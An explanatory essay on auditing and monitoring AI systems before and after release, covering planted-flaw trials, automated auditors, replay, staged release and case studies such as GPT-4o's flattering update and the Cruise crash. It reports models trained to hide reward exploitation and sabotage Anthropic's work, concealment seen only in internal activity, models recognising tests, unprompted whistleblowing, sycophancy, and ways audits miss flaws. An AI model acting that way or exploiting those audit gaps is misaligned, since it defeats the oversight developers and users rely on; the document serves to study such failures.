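Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic found that the model sometimes reported apparent wrongdoing by the organisation it was working for, without being told to. Anthropic described this in the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model. When Anthropic later ran Petri on models from several companies, it found the behaviour again.

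The researchers then looked for what causes models to report wrongdoing. They placed models as agents in fictional organisations, gave them routine jobs such as summarising documents for a meeting, and buried evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files. Then they removed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models reported most when their instructions gave them a lot of freedom and the organisation's leaders were involved. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 for reporting and GPT-5 about 0.25. Without the freedom to act, GPT-5 scored under 0.05.

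Some models even tried to report organisations for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models may follow familiar stories more than they weigh harm. This seems plausible, since a memo about secret dumping resembles the start of a film about pollution even if the water is clean. A benchmark question about whether an employee should report illegal dumping might have rewarded the same tendency. The clean-water case supports Anthropic's view that such reporting is inappropriate for current systems because they often see only part of the situation and could leak private information by mistake.

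An automated agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel also found what Anthropic calls Claude 4's "spiritual bliss" state, in which long conversations drifted into spiritual themes. A committee listing hazards in advance would probably not have included this behaviour.

In July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described another four unexpected failures in newer leading models, including helping with fraud and coaching whistleblowers (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*).

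For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of tests before its own staff could use the model as an agent. *Section 4a*, a summary of the April 2026 system card, reports that about 12 lines of testing ran in parallel and found no coherent misaligned goals. But the tests missed the most worrying behaviours, which emerged later. When the model broke rules, its internal activity regularly contained representations of rule-breaking and concealment, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them, so a judge that reads only transcripts would miss them. These behaviours still emerged before any general release, because Anthropic limited the model to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity.

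### Planted flaws

Developers can't tell from an ordinary audit how many unexpected problems it missed. Planted-flaw trials make misses measurable because researchers hide a known flaw in a model and then check whether auditors find it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit weaknesses in how its developers reward it and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams of human auditors found the flaw.

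In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on example conversations or on invented documents that describe the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An investigator program then chatted with each model, usually with one extra tool, and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

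| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| A helper model writes many passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many chats in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies many openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Petri's 50 most alarming or bizarre transcripts | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

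The second tool worked well on the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. When the target had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and it found the flaw in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model. It rarely found the flaw through ordinary chat.

Success also depended heavily on how the target models were trained. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, nine of the twelve extra tools made the investigator do worse than ordinary chat. Ten guesses is also generous when the list includes flattery and self-promotion, which someone might guess without talking to the model. It would be worth testing how often an investigator succeeds without access to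 the target.

Other trials used different flaws, clues and scoring, so their rates aren't directly comparable. The agent that Anthropic used on Claude 4 found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Another Anthropic agent found the hidden cause of a model's behaviour in 10 to 13% of its runs, but in 42% when a program pooled the findings of several investigations, according to Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*.

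### A person in the audit

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) compared an automated audit with one that also involved a person. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

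He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of deliberate sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for each harmless model. The program's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs.

The transcripts contained evidence against the other two models, and the judge had usually scored those transcripts correctly. One model had written in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. But all five models misbehaved in minor ways, so averaging the scores hid the few damning transcripts. Bowman found most of the damning transcripts by reading those with the highest scores. A drone's one fatal fault can similarly be hidden among 135 observables.

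Five models is a small sample, and coin tosses would get all five right about once in 32 attempts. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteur models to hide. Still, the trial gives a buyer a practical reason to ask who read the worst transcripts and for how long, as well as asking for the average score.

People who review runs also have to read them carefully. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming some runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2. The grader seemed wrong at first, but a closer look showed that the model had misstated the numbers in its own code and the grader was right.

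### From planted flaws to natural ones

Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden flaw and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 58% of such flaws, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has one from 10% to about 4.5%. If it catches 22%, the chance falls only to about 8%. A developer can't tell which figure applies without knowing whether natural flaws resemble planted flaws that are easy to detect or ones that are hard to detect.

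Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training alters a small part of a model in ways researchers can read fairly easily, while a natural flaw may be spread more widely. Auditors in a trial also know there may be a flaw to find. Finally, someone had to think of each planted flaw, so such a trial can't include a risk that nobody anticipated.

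Natural flaws may be easier to find than planted ones in one respect, because most of them are not flaws the system was trained to hide. For example, a refund agent that gives smaller refunds to people with poor English hasn't been trained to deny it. Still, poor results on planted flaws are a clear warning that an audit may be unreliable, and good results are only weak evidence that it will find natural flaws.

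Planting flaws in a model to test an audit can accidentally reveal a flaw the model already had. Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to behave in ten odd ways, one at a time, and checked whether Bloom could distinguish it from the same model without the instructions. Bloom could do so for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the model turned out to do about as much without the instructions.

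Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, it argues that the expected harm is low, which doesn't rule out such flaws. It also acknowledges that they may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, and this caution seems justified. The report raises its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less certain.

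Natural flaws may also stay hidden when a model recognises that it is being tested. According to figures quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal evidence linked this recognition to a choice the model made.

### Whose expectations the audit contains

Critics of automated audits object that people choose the seeds and tell the judge model what to look for, so an audit may find only the problems its designers already expected.

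The planted-flaw trials give this objection a good deal of support, because Petri's seeds narrowed the search even for an investigator program that was free to look elsewhere. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of Petri's default seeds concern opportunities for serious sabotage. Their investigator identified models that agreed with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts, compared with 17 without them. But for models with an excessive concern for animal welfare, it succeeded in only 37 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 without them. Investigators that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions of their own, and half of them tested suspicions they had taken from Petri, such as a drive for self-preservation.

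The results of an audit also depend on which models run it. In tests of political bias by Gupta and colleagues, Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model, while GPT-5's questions were mostly neutral. A different test compared a model that grows steadily more cheerful with an ordinary one. The gap between them was about 1 point when GPT-5 ran the conversations and about 6 points when other models did.

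Even a perfect judge would miss some harms because it reads one conversation at a time. If the refund agent gives a fluent customer £40 and a hesitant one £25, both transcripts may look polite and reasonable, and the unfairness appears only when someone compares them. A fixed set of paired cases would work better than Bloom for such comparisons, because Bloom can't guarantee that two test cases differ by exactly one word.

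Audits that rely on conversations with a single agent also miss problems that arise when agents work together. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. Anthropic has added seeds about collusion between agents, which shows that developers can extend the list of seeds once they know what is missing.

One reply to the objection is to let a program choose where to search. Abstractive red-teaming, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, searches for categories of user requests that reliably lead a model to violate its intended character. This makes the search less dependent on seeds, but somebody still has to define a violation. Petri's score for bizarre behaviour requires less definition, and Bowman found many of his incriminating examples by sorting on it. However, the score would not flag the sales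 pitch to the widow, because a polite pitch is not bizarre.

Developers can also compare a new model with the previous one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in long conversations, the model did better than Claude Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Such a comparison doesn't require a well-calibrated judge, since a judge that is too lenient is probably lenient towards both models. But the comparison can't reveal a fault that both models share to the same degree.

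Changes to the test can also look like changes in the model. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic by hiding the bait among ordinary material, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own. The developers read the transcripts and concluded that some models had not noticed the bait.

Outside testers are the most promising remedy, because they can bring different expectations. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI assessed each other's models, and the UK's AI Security Institute now uses the auditing tool Petri. However, these testers belong to the same profession and increasingly share tools, so they may agree only because they think alike. The same problem can affect capture-recapture estimates that compare the findings of two teams of engineers.

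Seeds are written in ordinary language, so a debt adviser or a nurse could write one without knowing how to program. Anthropic welcomes new seeds through GitHub, a website for programmers, so few nurses are likely to see the request. A company that sells a refund agent could instead pay a dozen debt advisers, interpreters and bereavement counsellors to write seeds for a day and to help choose what the judge should score.

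## Monitoring in trials and early use

Debt advisers and nurses can write audit tests only for harms they think of in time. Monitoring, which means recording and reviewing what a system does in trials or real use, can catch some of the harms they miss, because real people do things that no tester imagined. It can serve as a late stage of testing as long as the company is still willing to change or withdraw the system. Its main ethical drawback is that somebody may get hurt while the company is collecting evidence.

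### Running silently beside a person

In silent running, also called shadow mode, a person does the job as usual while the system receives the same information and records what it would have done. Only the person's decisions take effect. Reviewers then read the cases where the system's decision differed from the person's.

Suppose the parcel company had run its software silently beside the postman for a few months. One morning nobody answers the old man's door. The postman knocks on the window and fetches a neighbour, while the software records a completed delivery. A reviewer who saw this difference would learn that the deliveries had also served as visits, even though nobody had listed the loss of those visits as a risk. But somebody has to record what the postman does besides delivering parcels, because a log of delivery times would show no difference between him and the software.

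The software's mistakes put nobody at risk because the postman makes every decision, though residents give up some privacy. Because no robot is present, the company learns nothing about how people would respond to one, such as whether children would make a game of blocking it.

### Replaying past use

Replay, in which an unreleased model answers messages from past conversations, also keeps the model away from the public. The people in the records again lose some privacy, but they don't receive the model's advice.

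The best evidence on replay comes from Williams and colleagues, who analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They compared replay with a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the real rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, and the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. (This covers only the kinds of behaviour that both methods could measure.)

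Replay's forecasts of exact rates for GPT-5.4 did best on the behaviours that changed most, where a warning matters most. Of the 20 behaviours, 11 changed by at least half, and replay was more accurate than assuming no change for eight of them. It was more accurate for only three of the nine that changed less.

Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, so the artificial setting was the only difference from real use. They traced most of the largest forecast errors to that setting. With a perfect copy of the real setting, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

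Replay also helps with systems that can recognise a test. When the researchers asked a model to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. It labelled replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

Agents are harder to replay because they act. An unreleased refund agent can't issue real refunds during a test, so another model has to simulate the bank's replies. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. They showed a model one real and one simulated session and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past replies and read-only access to network services, the figure rose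 to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Replay normally tests only a model's next answer, so it can't show what a user would do after bad advice. Outsiders also lack the best data. Using public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but less accurate than a regulator would want.

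### Releasing to a few people first

In a staged release, the early users bear the risk, and so does anybody near them.

Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 10,000. If 1,000 people try it first, there is about a 90% chance that none of them is harmed and the company goes ahead. With 30,000 people, there is a 95% chance that at least one is harmed, and the average is three. If the company skips this stage and releases the update to 500 million people, it harms 50,000. Several stages, each with more people than the last, are therefore much better than one small trial.

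The calculation holds only if the harm appears quickly and somebody recognises it. Dependence on a flattering chatbot may take months to develop, so a two-week trial could miss it however many users took part. The volunteers may also be unusually confident people who would notice bad advice.

### Keeping a record for later

*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, 2017) proposes that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. This "ethical black box" would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state, so that investigators could find out after an accident what the robot had detected and why it acted as it did.

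A recorder does not protect the first person a robot harms. Everyone around the robot bears the risk, while the benefit goes to people who encounter it after someone has fixed the fault. The recorder's usefulness also depends on who can read its data. Aircraft recorders work well largely because independent investigators read them, but a robot's maker may be the only one with access to the data and may have strong reasons to withhold it.

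### Finding patterns in millions of conversations

No team can read a million conversations a day. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool that summarises and groups them:

1. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Another program turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and groups those that lie close together.
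3. A model gives each group a name and a description, then arranges the groups under broader headings.
4. The tool discards groups that are too small, to protect the people in them.

Anthropic's Clio identifies the topics of conversations without being given a list. Anthropic's researchers tested it on about 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, and it recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. In real use, it revealed a network of accounts producing spam to influence search engines, even though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

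In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic's researchers used a similar approach to study which values Claude expressed. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week, kept the 308,210 that involved some kind of judgement, and found 3,307 values in them. Most were unsurprising, such as professionalism, but Claude expressed "dominance" or "amorality" in small groups of conversations. The researchers think these conversations mostly came from users who had tricked the model into dropping its safeguards.

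Later work has looked for subtler harms. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might be weakening users' judgement or their grip on reality. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality. At that rate, a million conversations a day would include about 770 such cases. Users also tended to rate conversations with the potential for these harms more favourably than others, so a company that relies on ratings may be rewarding the behaviour that creates the risk.

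People using these tools must still decide what to look for. If each summary records only that a customer received a refund, grouping the summaries won't reveal that the refund agent pays hesitant customers less. Somebody has to request that the summaries include the amount and the customer's fluency. Step 4 also removes rare cases by design, so a harm that affects three people may never appear.

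### The flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The results of the company's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released it.

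By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI knew it had made a mistake. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had therefore already used a form of staged release. It failed because the company measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. The training had a similar flaw, because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked good alone may have caused the problem together, so testing them separately would not have been enough.

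Replaying old conversations would probably have caught the flattery in GPT-4o. Engineers could have given each version of the model conversations in which users described a risky plan, then counted how often it approved. Staff had discussed the flattery for some time, so it was hardly an unanticipated risk, but no test required for release measured it.

The testers' unease was the easiest warning to obtain. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases because of such judgements even when the metrics look good, and may add a trial phase for volunteers. Some of these judgements will be false alarms, but delaying a change to a chatbot's personality by a week does little harm.

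### The car that pulled over

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed what happened from two investigation reports:

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the woman |
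| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane; braking now would avoid her |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over and drags her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the taxi moving |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, about 20 feet on |

The taxi had misread the crash as a side impact and was carrying out a manoeuvre meant to make the road safer. It stopped dragging the woman only because it detected a wheel slipping. She survived with severe injuries.

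Cruise's safety record appeared good. State regulators had allowed it to charge for rides without a safety driver, and Cruise reported that over its first million driverless miles its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in comparable conditions. In a report that Cruise (2024) made public, the law firm Quinn Emanuel described the pedestrian injury it investigated as the company's first in over five million miles. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, later counted three pedestrian injuries among the incidents it reviewed (*ODI Resume*, 2025), so the claim may depend on the dates or definitions used.

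Even if the record was accurate, it was mostly evidence about avoiding crashes and contained almost nothing about how the car behaves after hitting someone. If a car has hit four people and behaved well afterwards each time, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is still 53%. Driving millions more miles would improve this estimate only if the car hit more pedestrians.

A test track and a dummy would have been much better. Testers could have put the dummy under the car and checked, without risk to anyone, whether the car moved. They would have had to think of this test first, and Cruise's staff described tracking a pedestrian through such a crash as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". But they could have identified the hazard without predicting the exact chain of events, by asking what might be under the car during a pullover manoeuvre.

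Koopman thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that a driver in the car could have prevented the dragging. The car might also have avoided it by waiting briefly for the remote staff. After the crash, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the car would have stayed still with the new version.

Cruise also gave NHTSA's investigators 1,113 reports involving a conflict with a pedestrian, only five of which ended in a collision. Near misses provide far more evidence than injuries, and a company can study them without waiting for somebody to get hurt.

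### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. US forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that lets staff plan strikes in minutes instead of hours or days. A person apparently approved the strike, so the system may not have been strictly autonomous, but the case suggests that human approval may provide limited protection.

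The press accounts differ on what went wrong:

- The military's target records were out of date, according to reports on a preliminary inquiry that Just Security summarises.
- An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went astray because the military's systems weren't connected. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes this to the Los Angeles Times.
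- Staff ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", as three sources told CNN. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the alerts were built into the software for developing targets.
- Staff cuts and over-reliance on AI contributed, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg about an unpublished Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) summarises their account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

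Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. These accounts may be compatible, because software can recommend a target from old data and people can then fail to check it.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings, which lawmakers demanded in July. Newsweek reported that they were still unpublished on November 26.

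The public also doesn't know which tests Maven had passed before the war. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first reported in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures matter for other strikes, but even perfect vehicle recognition wouldn't have corrected an old record that listed a school as part of a military base.

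During silent running before the war, analysts could have found the problem without risk to civilians by drawing targets at random from the list and comparing each with a recent satellite image. Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if 300 checks had found no wrong targets, the 3/n rule would still have allowed for up to about ten among those 1,000, so a careful commander would have checked them all.

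The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the error was preventable because such systems can flag old data and prompt further checks. If CNN's sources are right, though, people ignored the flags. Testers should therefore have counted how often staff in exercises approved a target despite a warning. Testing the software alone could not provide that figure, because it depends on both the machine and its operators.

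Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in it. If a supplier can't find out, the only way to establish this is from the military's own logs.

### Reporting incidents

The lessons from one company's monitoring mostly stay within that company. When companies must report incidents, a regulator can compare the incidents, warn other companies and demand the original recordings.

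California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives them 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A short deadline helps a regulator warn others while the danger lasts, but leaves less time to find the cause. Requiring developers to report quickly and correct the report later would allow both an early warning and a full investigation.

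Neither deadline would have protected ChatGPT's users in April 2025. OpenAI recognised the problem on Sunday and had restored the old version by about Tuesday. The flattery probably wouldn't have counted as a critical safety incident either, since SB 53 reserves that term for events such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Most of the ethical harms in this field, such as unfair refunds or a disclosed diagnosis, are much less severe.

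Cruise's conduct shows that a fast report may be of little use if it omits important facts. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 a.m., about six hours after the crash, and more than 100 employees knew before the company met regulators that day. Yet Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA. NHTSA discovered the omission from a video it had requested, and Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

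Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead regulators. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation. It also agreed to pay another $500,000, as the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A regulator should therefore get the raw recording along with the company's account of it.

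### Testing on the public

Critics object that monitoring in real use is an experiment on people who never agreed to take part, such as the woman in San Francisco, who had not ordered a taxi. Monitoring a release also does not make it safer for the first person it harms.

Companies can fairly argue that every release exposes the public to unknown risks, that monitoring at least lets them learn from it, and that people also die while they wait, since human drivers kill people every day. These arguments support careful release in general, but they aren't enough to justify any particular release. Cruise could have kept its cars on the road with safety drivers and learned much the same about its software, at a higher cost in wages.

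Staged release is a good answer to the objection only when a company has already used the methods that put nobody at risk. It is wrong to let a customer discover a fault that a dummy, a replay or a silent trial could have revealed. The worst likely harm should also be small or reversible. A company can apologise for a bad refund and pay the difference, but a first stage of ten missile strikes would be indefensible even under the closest monitoring.

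The people who bear the risk should know about it and be able to refuse. That is fairly easy to arrange when volunteers test a chatbot, but pedestrians can't opt out of a car trial on a public street, so a city or regulator has to decide for them and needs the power to end the trial. California used that power three weeks after the crash, when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits but left in place the company's permit for testing with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*.

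Before the release, the company should write down what it will measure and which results will make it stop. OpenAI's small trial gave a favourable result, but its testers were uneasy, and OpenAI had to decide on the spot which to believe. If it had written a rule a month earlier, when nobody was eager to launch, it might have held the update back until it found out what the testers had noticed.
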